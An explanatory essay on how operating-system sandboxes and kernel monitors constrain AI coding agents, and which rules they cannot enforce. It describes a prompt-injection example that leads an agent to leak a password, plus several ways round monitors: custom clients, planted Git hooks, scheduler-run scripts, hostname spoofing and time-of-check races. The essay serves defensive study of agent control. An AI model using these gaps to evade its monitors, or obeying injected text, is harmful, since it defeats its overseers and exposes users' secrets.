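# Whether operating-system sandboxes can enforce rules about the order and meaning of an AI agent's actions

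## What the kernel sees when an AI agent works

An operating-system sandbox restricts a running program from the outside, limiting which files it can read or change, which other programs it can start, and which network addresses it can reach. The kernel, the core of the operating system, enforces these limits because it controls files, processes, memory and network connections. To open a file, a program has to make a system call, a request that the kernel either carries out or rejects with an error. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (Steinder and Franke, 2026) describes the system call as the only legal crossing between a program and the kernel. Any program, whoever wrote it, has to use system calls to reach the disk or the network, so they are a good place for a check.

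A coding agent is a language model that works on a software project by reading files, running commands and editing code. People give such agents rules in ordinary language. Some rules refer to a folder or a network address, which system calls also specify. Other rules concern what has to happen first, what a message may contain, or whose systems the agent may touch, and no system call has a field for any of that. Whether a sandbox can enforce these other rules depends on how much of a task's meaning remains in the system calls it produces.

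### A bug fix under four rules

Suppose a developer types one sentence to a coding agent: fix the login bug, commit the fix and upload a status report. (To commit a change is to record it in the project's history, usually with the program Git.) The agent works under four rules:

1. Write only inside the project.
2. Run the tests before committing.
3. Send no secret with the report.
4. Act only on systems the user has authorised.

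The project folder holds a configuration file containing a password, which the agent is allowed to read because the software will not start without it. The sandbox gives the agent no network connection of its own. A mediator, a component outside the sandbox, sends approved requests on the agent's behalf, and the reporting service is an approved destination. The reporting part of this set-up follows *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, in which Singh and Srinivasa (2026) built small test tasks around it. They were studying what leaves the machine, so they deliberately let the agent read the secret. A ban on reading would have stopped their attacks for an unrelated reason.

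### From the sentence to the tool call

The developer's sentence goes first to the harness, the software around the language model that runs its loop, passes on its requests and returns the results. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the harness of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. This harness builds a prompt by placing the sentence after descriptions of the available tools, a message about the sandbox's permissions, standing instructions from the developer or the project, and the current folder. The model then produces either a final message or a tool call, a structured request to the harness such as "run this command". If it produces a tool call, the harness carries it out, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This loop may repeat hundreds of times for one sentence from the user.

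Nearly everything the four rules refer to exists in words at this level. The prompt can contain the rules, the description of the bug and the name of the reporting service. Some information is already missing, though. In Codex, the harness receives the model's reasoning as a short summary and a block of encrypted text that OpenAI's servers can decrypt. The tool call in Bolin's example contains the tool's name (`shell`), a command that prints a README file, and the folder to run it in. The reason for printing the file is in the summary next to the call, but the shell never receives the summary.

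The agent's stated reason for a tool call may also be wrong or come from an attacker. In prompt injection, an attacker places text in material the agent reads so that the model treats it as an instruction. For example, a line in the project's README might tell contributors to attach the configuration file to every status report. If the model follows that line, its explanation ("the contributing guide requires this") can sound sensible even though the tool call serves the attacker's purpose. A check that uses these explanations has more information than the kernel, but it can also be fooled in more ways.

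### From the tool call to the system calls

Running commands is the most common kind of tool call for both Claude and Codex, according to *TraceLab* (2026), a study of the load that coding agents put on model servers. Most of the work therefore passes through a shell, a program that reads a line of text and starts other programs. These programs, called child processes, can start more of their own.

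When an agent commits code, the harness gives the shell a line beginning `git commit`. The shell starts Git with `execve`, the system call that loads a new program, and the kernel receives the program's path and arguments, which still resemble the instruction. But there is no system call for committing. Git reads some files, writes compressed data under the project's `.git` folder and renames a small file so that the branch points to the new version. A different program could make the same writes and produce a valid commit. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *ActPlane*, which describes a system that enforces agents' rules in the kernel, that a rule that looks for the `git` command does not cover a custom Git client.

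The bug fix itself is even harder to recognize from its system calls. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the request "find and fix the bug in the authentication module". It might turn into calls that open files, an `execve` of the compiler `gcc` and an `execve` of `python` to run the tests, none of which identifies the task as a bug fix.

A task also doesn't produce a fixed sequence of kernel events. In *AgentLens*, Hong (2026) ran ten agent frameworks on the same eleven coding tasks and counted program starts. The median per tool call was 117.2 in MetaGPT, 51.6 in SWE-agent and 3.0 in CAMEL. Part of the gap exists because Hong kept each framework's own definition of a tool call, and some frameworks do more in one call than others. But the number of child processes in a whole run also depended more on the framework than on the task, and 63% of its variance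 came from neither. A rule written in terms of kernel events has to cover all these ways of doing the same task.

An agent can make thousands of system calls during a single task. *AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) describes a system that checks an agent's system calls before the kernel executes them. One bug-fixing task required 28,167 decisions on average, in runs of at most 40 rounds of the agent loop. That count covers only files, program starts, network use and process management. Some of these calls look suspicious but are harmless. For example, commands that list files often open `/etc/passwd`, the system's list of user accounts, to print an owner's name instead of a number.

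A check on tool calls and a sandbox thus work from different material. Singh and Srinivasa set the two side by side for the tools in their experiments:

| Action | Available to a check on the tool call | Available to the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Read a file | The path in the request | The path after the system has resolved it |
| Write a file | The path in the request | Whether that part of the file system allows writing |
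| Send data to a service | The service's name and the message body | The network destination |
| Run a shell command | The text of the command | The file and network limits that the command runs into |

The right-hand column conveys less meaning, but it can reveal actions that don't appear in the tool call or its output. Joos and Pradel describe a malicious tool called `validate_patch`, which checks a code change as advertised and then silently deletes `/etc/gshadow`, a file of group passwords. The tool call and its output both look harmless, and the deletion shows up only as a system call.

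### Effects without purposes

The kernel handles every byte that a program writes to a file or sends over a connection, because it does the copying. But it has no information about what those bytes mean, and if the program encrypted them first, it receives only the encrypted form. Joos and Pradel compare two connections to port 443, the usual port for encrypted web traffic. One fetches a software package from a public registry and the other carries stolen data to an attacker's server. Both reach the kernel as a `connect` call to a numerical address. The developer's original sentence also passes through the local kernel as part of the prompt, because the model usually runs on a remote machine, but Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgentLoupe* that it does so inside an encrypted stream.

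Encryption is a practical obstacle to reading an agent's traffic, but monitoring tools can get around it. AgentSight and AgentLoupe both use eBPF, a facility for running small, pre-checked programs inside the Linux kernel, to attach probes to the functions that encrypt and decrypt the traffic. The probes copy the text, including the prompt, while it is still readable.

Purpose is harder to detect, because two actions with opposite purposes can produce the same event. Joos and Pradel describe an agent that appends a line to `~/.bashrc`, a file of commands that a shell runs whenever it starts. If the user asked for a folder to be added to the shell's search path, the write carries out the request. If the user asked for a README update, the write is unnecessary and may be an attacker's way of running code later. The system call can have identical arguments in both cases. Bao and colleagues make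 the same point about `/etc/crontab`, which lists commands for the system to run on a schedule. Whether a write to that file is benign or malicious depends on the request that prompted it.

The kernel can record that a connection opened and how much data went out. It can't see whether the service at the other end filed a report, deleted a customer's records or sent a thousand emails, because that happens on another machine with its own kernel. Steinder and Franke observe that no existing operating-system abstraction classifies operations as reversible or irreversible, or requires higher authority for the irreversible ones.

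So "cannot observe" has a fairly narrow meaning. The kernel can observe the agent's effects on the kernel's own machine, but not the agent's purposes or what a remote service does with a request. It also may not connect an effect with the agent. Bao and colleagues staged an attack in which an agent wrote a script and a schedule entry. The system's scheduler later ran the script in a process that was not descended from the agent's. A monitor that follows only the agent's child processes would have missed the script's execution.

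### What a monitor depends on

A monitor watches a program's actions and can stop any that break a rule. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, Nvidia, several universities and elsewhere, applies two old ideas from computer security to agents. Complete mediation means that every action the rule covers passes through the monitor. The trusted computing base is the set of components that must work correctly for the rule to be enforced. In the paper's scheme, it includes the operating system, the isolation mechanisms, the monitor and the policy, but not the model, which is treated as untrusted.

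Complete mediation can easily fail. Bolin writes that the Codex sandbox applies only to the shell tool that Codex provides. Tools from other servers, which users can connect through the Model Context Protocol, have to enforce their own limits. A rule about everything the agent does would therefore need further enforcement for those tools. The bug-fix example has a similar problem, because the mediator sends the status report from outside the sandbox, where the sandbox's network restrictions do not apply.

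The trusted computing base varies a good deal between designs. ActPlane's consists of its enforcement engine in the kernel and the rules that a higher authority loaded before the agent started. AgentBouncer uses a language model to judge unclear cases, so Joos and Pradel list the company that serves the model among the parties they trust. A monitor that uses more context usually has more components that can fail.

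### Checks on form and rules about meaning

A syntactic check looks at the form of a request, such as its type, path, program name or address. Examples are "refuse any write to a path outside this folder" and "refuse any connection except to this address". A program can apply these rules without knowing the agent's task, and Linux has mechanisms for such restrictions, including Landlock and seccomp. A semantic constraint depends on what an action means in the task, as in "change only the files that the bug fix requires" or "send only what the recipient is entitled to read". *AgenticOS* (2026), a proposal for a new kind of operating system, distinguishes between whether a process may access a resource and whether an external effect conforms to the declared intent of the task.

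*Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a specification for products that control agents while they run, describes similar limits for kernel monitors. It states that they can enforce fixed prohibitions on addresses, file paths and system calls, but cannot evaluate whether an action fits the user's intent or whether a combination of actions breaks a policy. The claim about combinations seems too broad, since a monitor can record earlier events. However, there is a proof that some rules cannot be decided from events, even with a complete record.

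Whether a monitor can check a rule by form alone also depends on the details someone has given it. Zheng and colleagues stress in the ActPlane paper that "Run the tests before committing" gives a monitor nothing to match until someone specifies which command runs the project's tests. The monitor can then look for a program name, an exit status and an order of events, which are all matters of form. The other rules in the example have similar gaps. "Project" needs a folder path, "secret" needs a way to recognise one, and "authorised" needs a list or a person to ask.

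Whoever fills these gaps can make mistakes. For example, a monitor might always require the agent to run the test command, even though that command runs only half the tests. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* notes that enforcing a policy does not establish that it captures what the user's instructions meant, and that how to verify this is still an open research problem.

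## Rules about files and network addresses in coding-agent sandboxes

Of the four rules in the bug-fix example, "write only inside the project" is the one a sandbox is most likely to be able to enforce, because it is the closest to something the kernel already checks. A program has to give a path to open a file, and that path either leads into the project folder or it doesn't.

OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, and OpenShell, an NVIDIA runtime that encloses other developers' agents, all enforce some version of rules about files and network addresses. All three rely on protections that Linux and macOS already offered, as the magazine Open Source For You notes of OpenShell. The defaults below come from Anthropic's documentation, OpenAI's *Sandbox* and NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance*.

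| | Claude Code | Codex | OpenShell |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the sandbox applies | After the user turns it on | By default | Whenever OpenShell runs the agent |
| What it encloses | Shell commands and the processes they start | Commands that Codex runs and the processes they start | The whole agent |
| How it limits files | Seatbelt on macOS, bubblewrap on Linux | Seatbelt on macOS, bubblewrap on Linux | Landlock |
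| Where the agent can write | The working folder and a temporary folder | The workspace | The working folder and `/tmp` |
| What it can read | Nearly the whole computer | Most files, unless a profile narrows this | Only listed paths |

### What a seccomp filter can read

Seccomp is a Linux facility that lets a process load a small filter, which the kernel runs before each of the process's system calls. The filter can allow a call, make it fail, or pass it to another program for a decision. Child processes inherit the filter and can't remove it.

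The filter receives the system call's number and arguments, all as plain numbers, which are sometimes enough to enforce a rule. For example, when a program creates a network socket, one argument is a code for the kind of network, and OpenShell's filter permits four of these codes and refuses the rest. The filter also refuses some calls whatever their arguments, such as `mount`, which attaches file systems, and `ptrace`, which lets one process inspect and control another. It also refuses `io_uring_setup`, which sets up a queue through which a program can request file operations without making a separate system call for each. A filter on system calls would miss those operations.

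To open `/project/login.py`, a program stores the path as text in its own memory and passes the kernel a pointer, the memory address where the text starts. The filter receives the address but can't read the text stored there, so it can't distinguish a request to open the login code from a request to open the system's password file. In the common forms of the call, it can distinguish reading from writing, because the call passes that choice as a plain number.

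SydBox, another Linux sandbox, uses a common workaround. Its filter passes such calls to a helper program outside the kernel, which follows the pointer and reads the path. Network addresses require the same workaround, because calls also pass them by pointer.

### When an argument changes after the check

The helper is vulnerable to an old problem called a time-of-check-to-time-of-use race. Suppose a program has two threads, which run at the same time and share memory. One thread asks to open a harmless file, and the helper reads the path and approves it. Before the kernel carries out the call, the other thread overwrites the path in memory. The kernel then reads the new path and opens a file the helper didn't approve. The race can also happen with the path's text unchanged, if a program replaces a folder along the path with a link to somewhere else.

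Designers of early sandboxes had to deal with this problem because they put the decision in an ordinary program. Janus, a research sandbox from 1996, intercepted an application's system calls and had a separate process, the monitor, approve or reject each one. A related difficulty, described in the Rutgers course notes *Application Sandboxing*, is that the monitor has to keep its own copy of the operating system's state. If the application starts a new process, the monitor has to start one too, and it has to track every socket through its sequence of calls. According to MIT lecture notes, operating systems later moved sandboxing into the kernel partly to avoid such problems.

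Landlock is one of these later mechanisms. Before starting an untrusted program, a process lists folders and the kinds of access to allow in each. The kernel applies the list to the process and all its descendants, which can add restrictions but not remove them. When one of them opens a file, the kernel copies the path into its own memory, follows any links to find the actual file, and then checks the Landlock rules. The kernel therefore checks the same file it is about to open, and overwriting the path in the program's memory no longer has any effect.

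Seatbelt, the sandbox framework built into macOS, also makes its checks in the kernel. According to Anthropic's guide to sandbox environments, its rules must therefore name resolved paths. On a Mac, `/tmp` is a link to `/private/tmp`, so a rule has to name `/private/tmp` to work.

OpenShell requires the version of Landlock introduced in Linux 6.2 because that version lets a ban on writing include truncation, which shortens or empties a file without writing data to it.

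### Namespaces and the outbound proxy

Bubblewrap, the tool that Claude Code and Codex use on Linux, enforces the same rule differently. It uses namespaces, which give a group of processes their own view of part of the system. A mount namespace gives them their own arrangement of the file system. Codex's sandbox mounts the whole disk as read-only, then mounts the project folder over it as writable, then makes certain subfolders read-only again. Writes outside the writable areas fail with the same error as writes to a read-only disk.

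A network namespace does something similar for connections. It gives the sandboxed processes their own network with no route to the internet, so any attempt by a program to reach the internet fails.

Most coding tasks need some network access, if only to download packages. Claude Code therefore runs a proxy, a program that makes connections on behalf of other programs, outside the sandbox. The proxy checks each requested hostname against an allowlist that starts empty. Common tools find the proxy through environment variables. A tool that ignores those variables, as most database drivers do, can't bypass the allowlist, but it can't reach allowed hosts either.

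The check on hostnames is weaker than the check on files. The proxy relies on the hostname that the client supplies and doesn't decrypt traffic by default, so Anthropic warns that sandboxed code may be able to reach a host that isn't on the allowlist by giving the name of one that is. The allowlist also can't prevent code from sending a permitted host data that should stay on the machine.

### A write and a connection through OpenShell

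OpenShell combines most of these mechanisms and divides the work between components with different levels of trust. According to *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026), a supervisor makes the network decisions from outside the agent's container or virtual machine. A small unprivileged process runs inside it, next to the agent. *Airlock* calls this process the broker, while NVIDIA calls it "the sandbox". The user supplies a policy that lists the permitted paths, programs and destinations.

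The supervisor sends the file policy to the broker with a request to launch the agent. The broker creates a child process, which applies the Landlock rules and seccomp filters to itself before loading the agent's program. When the agent, or a compiler several processes below it, later opens `login.py` for writing, the kernel checks that the file is in a writable folder and returns a handle. Landlock doesn't check later writes through that handle, so the kernel decides whether to allow them before the program supplies any of the new content. The supervisor takes no part in the write, and the operator has to recreate the sandbox to change the file rules.

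A connection takes a longer route. NVIDIA's *Architecture* sets out its stages, and the guide to best practices adds the details of the checks. Suppose the package manager `npm` needs to download a library:

1. `npm` makes a system call to open the connection. A seccomp filter intercepts it and notifies the broker.
2. The broker identifies the calling program from the kernel's own process records, because the agent could put any name it likes on a command line. OpenShell also recorded a fingerprint of the program's file when it first ran, and denies the connection if the file has since changed.
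3. The broker forwards the request to the supervisor over an authenticated channel.
4. The supervisor looks for a policy entry that matches the host, the port and the program. If there is none, it refuses. If there is one, it looks up the host's numerical address and rejects internal addresses that the policy hasn't declared.
5. The supervisor opens the real connection itself and relays the data. The agent holds only a placeholder for any password or key, and the supervisor substitutes the real one where the policy allows it.

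The last step also deals with the check-to-use race. The address was originally behind a pointer in `npm`'s memory, but the supervisor connects to the destination it has checked, so a later change to that memory doesn't redirect the connection. An agent that avoids the broker has no other way to reach the network. In Docker, for example, OpenShell turns off the container's networking and leaves only a private channel to the supervisor.

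For web services, the supervisor can also check the method and path of each request, so an operator can let the agent read from a service but not delete from it. The operator has to turn this check on, and by default it logs requests that break the rules but still forwards them. NVIDIA recommends starting with this setting to find out whether the rules fit the agent's normal traffic. The rules block requests only after the operator switches to enforcement.

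OpenShell also includes a program that uses formal verification to prove what the agent's proposed network rules would permit. It flags any rule that would open a new host to requests carrying credentials, or permit a new kind of request, and leaves it for a person to approve. That person has to judge whether the task needs the added access, because the proof establishes only how much more the agent could reach.

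The supervisor's position is fairly new. As of May 2026, NVIDIA's *How OpenShell Works* described the supervisor as running inside every sandbox, next to the agent it restricted. The current design separates them so that an agent that takes over its own container doesn't also take over the component that decides which connections to allow.

Abdollahi and colleagues would separate the agent and its supervisor further. Landlock belongs to the kernel that the agent's processes run on, so an agent that compromises that kernel escapes the file rules. They cite cases in which agents used misconfigurations and software bugs to escape from containers and virtual machines. Their system, Airlock, puts the agent and the supervisor in two virtual machines that the processor's hardware isolates from each other, and moves a second check on files into the supervisor's machine. In tests on a development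 board that imitates the required hardware, the prototype lost under 15% of file-system performance and half or more of its network bandwidth. They say Airlock still enforces the policy after the agent's kernel is compromised, but doesn't establish the intent of an action that the policy permits.

### The argument for enforcing rules below the harness

The harness has far more context than the kernel, but inspecting each command before it runs can't replace an operating-system sandbox. NVIDIA's AI Red Team, a group that attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, explains in *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* that once a command has started another program, the harness can neither see nor control what that program does. According to the red team, attackers often exploit this by reaching a restricted tool through an approved one.

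In the bug-fix example, the harness might approve `npm test` because running the tests is part of the job. The command starts a test runner, which loads the project's test files, including any the agent has just written. If one of them contains code that overwrites a file in the developer's home folder, the harness has approved only the command `npm test`, not the code in the test file. The kernel still receives the request to open the target file and rejects it.

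The text of a command is little guide to what it will run, as an example in Claude Code's documentation shows. Users can exempt commands from the sandbox by pattern, but a pattern for `docker` doesn't match `/usr/local/bin/docker` or a script that calls `docker` internally. This is harmless for an exemption, because the unmatched command stays in the sandbox, but a ban that used the same matching would let those calls through.

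The kernel can enforce a limit without identifying the program or interpreting the command. Child processes inherit the limit, a property that NVIDIA and OpenAI both emphasise in describing their products. The case for kernel limits is therefore strong wherever a path or an address can express the rule.

An allowlist of hosts can't distinguish fetching code from publishing it when both connect to the same host, though the developer may well want to approve only the publishing. Claude Code keeps a rule type that forces a prompt for chosen commands, such as `git push`, even when they run in the sandbox. So the red team seems to overstate the case when it suggests that limits on files and network addresses should make blocks on particular commands redundant, though still useful as a backup.

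### What "write only inside the project" guarantees

The folder that stands in for "the project" doesn't quite match it. Claude Code and OpenShell also allow writes to a temporary folder, because many ordinary tools need one. With Git, a developer can keep a second working copy of a project in its own folder, called a worktree, while the project's history stays in the `.git` folder of the original. Most people would consider that history part of the project, but it is outside the worktree, so Claude Code opens the shared `.git` folder for writing because the agent couldn't commit otherwise.

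The resulting boundary provides a strong guarantee. Even if a prompt injection changes what the agent tries to do, and the agent writes a new program in any language to do it, the kernel will still block any attempt to open a file outside the writable folders.

The guarantee holds only for actions inside the sandbox. Claude Code's own file-editing tools and the helper programs a user connects run outside it, under a separate permission system. If a command fails in the sandbox, the agent may ask to rerun it outside, and in some modes nobody has to approve this. If a required package is missing at startup, Claude Code by default runs commands without a sandbox. An administrator can use settings to forbid the retry and to stop Claude Code from starting without a sandbox.

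The rule also permits many actions the developer wouldn't want. Suppose the project contains `session.py` and `session_old.py`, and the bug fix makes `session_old.py` unnecessary. If the agent deletes `session.py` instead, the kernel allows it, because both files are in a writable folder and the path doesn't show which one is obsolete. Anthropic's guide to sandbox environments acknowledges that the agent can modify the code under any approach that leaves the project writable.

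A sandbox may remove a check that would have caught a mistake. OpenAI notes that actions already allowed inside the Codex sandbox run without extra review. In Claude Code's auto-allow mode, a shell command can change project files without a prompt when the file-editing tool would have required one. Claude Code still sends deletions through its permission system, but only if it detects that they target a critical path.

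Developers can narrow the writable area if they know in advance what the agent should leave alone. An example in OpenAI's *Permissions* makes a workspace writable, keeps one of its subfolders read-only, and denies access to files ending in `.env`, which often hold passwords. For a bug fix, though, nobody may know which files need changing until the agent finds the bug.

### Files with a reader outside the sandbox

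Deleting the wrong file damages only the project, but some permitted writes have effects well beyond it because other software later reads the written file and acts on it.

Git supports hooks, which are scripts that it runs automatically at certain moments, such as before a commit. They are ordinary files in the `.git` folder. If a sandbox let an agent write anywhere inside the project, the agent could add a hook. The next time the developer committed something from their own terminal, Git would run that script with all of the developer's access. The agent would have followed the sandbox's rule about where it could write, but the file would still have effects outside the sandbox.

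NVIDIA's red team treats this as a general weakness of coding agents. Many agents load hooks, tool settings and similar configuration from the project folder, and often run the resulting commands outside the sandbox. A planted configuration file can also affect everyone who copies the project. The red team bases its advice on its own experience but doesn't describe individual cases. It lists three mandatory controls against the most serious attacks: limits on network access, limits on writes outside the workspace, and a ban on changing configuration files.

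This is a semantic problem because a file's effect depends on which program reads it. The same bytes at the same path may be inert on one machine and run as a command on another, depending on which editor the developer has installed. The effect can also change after the write if the developer installs a new tool. The system call contains none of this information, so to judge the write, a monitor would need to know which programs will later open the file and how they will interpret it.

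Write protection relies on a list of paths, drawn up in advance, to files that trusted software treats as configuration. The kernel then stops the agent from changing those files. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* listed Claude Code's own settings files as protected, along with the hooks and configuration in a shared Git folder. By October, it also listed shell startup files, the settings folders of two families of code editors, and definitions of the agent's skills, commands and connected tools. Some of these additions may reflect fuller documentation rather than new protection. The people who maintain the list have to keep up with every program that might read the folder the agent works in.

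The October list also has some odd entries, including `HEAD`, `objects` and `refs`. Git treats a folder containing items with these names as a repository, whoever put them there, so on Linux Claude Code deletes any that appear at the top of the working folder while a sandboxed command is running. If this rule is applied literally, a graphics project would lose a new folder of 3D models that the agent named `objects`. The protections can also disrupt legitimate work, since merging two versions of a project fails if Git needs to replace a protected file.

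Codex makes the whole `.git` folder read-only in its workspace mode, which also prevents a sandboxed command from committing. Claude Code protects only Git's hooks and configuration, so the agent can commit, but the protection depends on having identified the right files inside `.git`.

The list of protected paths can also miss files that don't exist yet. Anthropic offers its sandbox as a separate package that can enclose a whole program. On Linux, this package builds the list once at launch, so it leaves out anything the agent creates later. The list covers the top of the project reliably, and the package searches a few levels further down. On macOS, the package checks each write against the protected paths as it happens, so it covers a repository the agent creates during a session.

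Another option is to sandbox the programs that read the agent's files as well. NVIDIA's red team recommends enclosing the entire code editor and everything it starts, and Anthropic's package can do this for Claude Code itself. A hook that runs inside the sandbox has no more access than the agent that wrote it. This protection lasts only while all of these programs run inside the sandbox. Anthropic cautions that a session able to write to Claude Code's configuration can leave behind hooks or permissions that take effect the next time the user starts Claude Code without the sandbox.

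Some files can't go on a list of write-protected files because the agent's task is to change them. A developer who wants an agent to change the login code has to let it write to that code, and someone will eventually run the result outside the sandbox, on a laptop or a company server. The same is true of build files and test scripts. Anthropic gives the example of a user who exempts `docker compose`, which starts programs according to a file in the project, from the sandbox. The agent can edit that file and then run the command with the user's full access. For unattended runs, Anthropic advises reviewing the writable paths afterwards. A reviewer can read a changed build file and work out what it will do when someone runs it. The kernel didn't have that information when it allowed the write.

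## Which rules a monitor can decide from events alone

The sandboxes described so far check each request on its own. Landlock, for example, treats an agent's write to a project file the same way whether or not the tests have run. Enforcing "run the tests before committing" requires a monitor that records earlier events. Computer scientists have worked out which rules such a monitor can enforce, and there are some it cannot enforce however much it records.

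### What stopping a program can achieve

Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) studies monitors that follow a program step by step and stop it when the next step would break a rule. Firewalls and most operating-system protections work this way. Such a monitor can use only the trace, which is the sequence of events the current run has produced. It has no information about what the program will do later or what it would have done with different input.

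Schneider derived three conditions that a rule must meet before such a monitor can enforce it:

1. The rule must classify each run by itself, without reference to other runs.
2. A violation must be final. The program might end at any moment, so the monitor can't let a forbidden step through in the hope that a later step will make up for it.
3. Every violation must show up after a finite number of steps, or the monitor would never have a reason to act.

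A rule that meets all three is a safety property, in the technical sense that whenever a run breaks the rule, there is a point after which no continuation can repair it. "Write only inside the project" is a safety property because the first write outside the project breaks the rule permanently. Rules about history can also be safety properties, such as the access rules Basin et al. (2012) mention that depend on what a program did earlier.

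A monitor that refused every action would never let a program break a safety property, but it would also make the program useless. Theorists therefore usually require a monitor to be both sound and transparent, as Cassar (2018) explains in *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement*. This means that the monitor always enforces the rule, and that it doesn't interfere with a program that already follows the rule, or at most changes the program's behaviour into something equivalent.

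### An automaton for "tests before commit"

Schneider describes these monitors as security automata. An automaton is in one of a set of states, and its current state determines which events are permitted and which state follows each one. If an event isn't permitted, the monitor intervenes. His first example forbids a program from sending messages after it has read a file, which requires only two states, "no file read" and "file read".

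"Run the tests before committing" also needs two states, "untested" and "tested", if it means that the tests must have passed since the last edit. The automaton starts in "untested". It moves to "tested" when the tests pass and back to "untested" when the agent edits a file. In "tested" it permits a commit and stays in that state. In "untested" it has no move for a commit, so the monitor refuses the commit.

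If the agent edits `login.py`, passes the tests and then commits, the automaton stays in "untested" after the edit and moves to "tested" after the tests, so the monitor permits the commit. If the agent instead passes the tests before editing `login.py`, the automaton moves to "tested" and then back to "untested", so the monitor refuses the commit. Both traces contain the same three events, so a check of the commit alone couldn't distinguish them.

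The monitor here needs to store only one bit. Some safety properties need memory that grows as the program runs, such as a rule that a value must always equal the sum of all earlier values, but Schneider expected practical security rules to need little. He also pointed out that events that don't change the automaton's state never have to be sent to it. Most of the thousands of system calls an agent makes while fixing a bug don't change the state.

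It is harder to say which system calls count as an edit, a passed test or a commit. Schneider warned that the program in his own example may have many ways to send a message, some obscure, and that the automaton enforces the intended rule only if its definition of "send" covers them all. The custom Git client that evades a rule about the `git` command is a recent case of the same problem.

### Rules that need something to happen

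"The report must eventually be sent" is a liveness property, a rule that requires something good to happen at some point. No finite trace violates it, because the agent could always send the report next. The monitor therefore never reaches a point where it should act, and stopping the agent would only prevent the report from being sent.

With a deadline of ten minutes, the rule becomes a safety property, since a violation now occurs at a definite time. A monitor that can only refuse actions still can't enforce it, because when the ten minutes run out there is no action to refuse. Schneider gives a similar example, a rule that nobody may wait longer than a set number of seconds for a resource. Stopping the program doesn't prevent the violation, because time keeps passing. So this kind of monitor can enforce only safety properties, and not all of them.

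Schneider notes that counting the program's steps instead of seconds makes the waiting rule enforceable, since stopping the program also stops the count. A developer could likewise allow the agent at most 100 further actions before it sends the report. If the agent hadn't sent the report by the hundredth action, the monitor would halt it, which would satisfy the rule but leave the developer without a report.

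Another of Schneider's automata suggests a better substitute. It forbids a seller to do anything except deliver the service once a customer has paid. Similarly, a monitor could refuse every action after the commit except sending the report. The agent would be unable to move on to other work, though it could still stop and do nothing.

### Rules that compare several runs

Non-interference requires that what an outsider can observe doesn't depend on a secret. Suppose the password in the project's configuration file is `tiger` and the agent's status report ends with "5 warnings". The number might be the true count of warnings, or it might reveal the length of the password. A monitor can't tell which from the trace of this run alone. If the same task with the password `elephant` produced "8 warnings" and nothing else had changed, the report would depend on the password.

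Non-interference fails Schneider's first condition because it is a rule about a set of runs. Forbidding additional runs can never break a safety property, but it can break non-interference by creating a leak. For example, if every report can occur with every password, a reader learns nothing about the password from the report. If a monitor then blocks certain combinations, the remaining reports may reveal something about the password.

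In practice, monitors meant to prevent leaks enforce a stricter rule about single runs, such as the ban on sending after reading a file. Such a rule can prevent the leak, but it also forbids runs that leak nothing. In the bug-fix example, the ban would block every status report, because the agent has to read the configuration file to start the software.

### Monitors that hold back or add actions

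Later theorists considered monitors that can do more than refuse an action. An edit automaton, a model introduced by Ligatti and colleagues, can suppress an action while the program continues, and can insert actions of its own. According to *On Runtime Enforcement via Suppressions* (2018), this lets it enforce some liveness properties, as well as renewal properties, under which an acceptable run keeps returning to a point where the actions so far satisfy the property.

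Suppose every report announcing a fix must be followed by a commit. When the agent tries to send the report, a monitor that can only allow or refuse actions may err either way. If it allows the report, the agent may break the rule by never committing. If it refuses, it may block an agent that was about to commit. An edit automaton can hold the report and release it only once the commit comes.

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, makes the same point about agents' tool calls, using the example of a payment and its confirmation. He proves that no monitor can soundly and transparently enforce a rule linking the two if it must decide on the payment immediately and the payment can't be undone. Letting the monitor replace one action with another doesn't make any more rules enforceable.

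A monitor can hold an action back only while nothing outside needs to react to it. *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (Khoury and Hallé, 2018) quotes Ligatti and colleagues' example of email, where a monitor can't simulate sending a message, wait for the program to receive an answer, and then suppress the message. The mediator in the bug-fix example could hold a status report for a few minutes, but not if the agent needs the ticket number that the reporting service returns.

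Khoury and Hallé therefore classify actions by the control a monitor has over them. A monitor may be able to insert some actions as well as block them, such as opening a file. It can add a delay but not remove one, and it can block an email but not write one. It can only observe some other events. Inserting an action is most practical when everything happens on the same machine. For instance, a monitor could respond to an untested commit by running the tests itself.

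### Automata inside the Linux kernel

*Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF* (Galletta, 2026) describes BPFence, a system that turns rules about sequences of events into automata and runs them inside the Linux kernel. Galletta designed it for servers that many customers share and didn't test it on AI agents, but it shows how much of Schneider's theory can be implemented in a current kernel.

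BPFence uses eBPF, the facility that AgentSight and AgentLoupe use to read agents' traffic. With eBPF, an administrator can add a small program to a running kernel without changing the kernel's code. The kernel's verifier first checks the program, and rejects it if it might not finish or might access memory it shouldn't. If the program passes, the kernel attaches it to a hook, a fixed point in the kernel's code, and runs it each time execution reaches that point.

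The type of hook an eBPF program is attached to determines what it can do. Security hooks run just before the kernel carries out a sensitive operation, and a program attached to one can make the operation fail. Tracepoints, another type, report events that have already happened. Programs at different hooks can share data through maps, which are tables in kernel memory that persist between events. For example, one program can record that a process has read a file, and another can check that record when the same process tries to open a connection.

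BPFence's rules are formulas of temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events. The core language combines three operators: "once" (something happened earlier), "always" (something holds at every step) and "eventually, within a time limit". In practice, a rule forbids an event outright, forbids it after certain earlier events, or requires one event to follow another before a deadline.

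Galletta's main example is a rule meant to stop an attacker who has broken into one machine from moving to another. The rule tracks whether a process reads a private key for SSH, a protocol for logging in to other machines, and then connects to the port SSH uses. If the process then tries to start another program, the kernel kills it. Seccomp can't express this rule because its filters keep no record of earlier calls.

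The compiler accepts "deny" or "kill" only if every event in the rule has a kernel hook that can block it. A rule with a deadline, such as closing every file within five seconds of opening it, can only raise an alert, for the reason Schneider gave about clocks.

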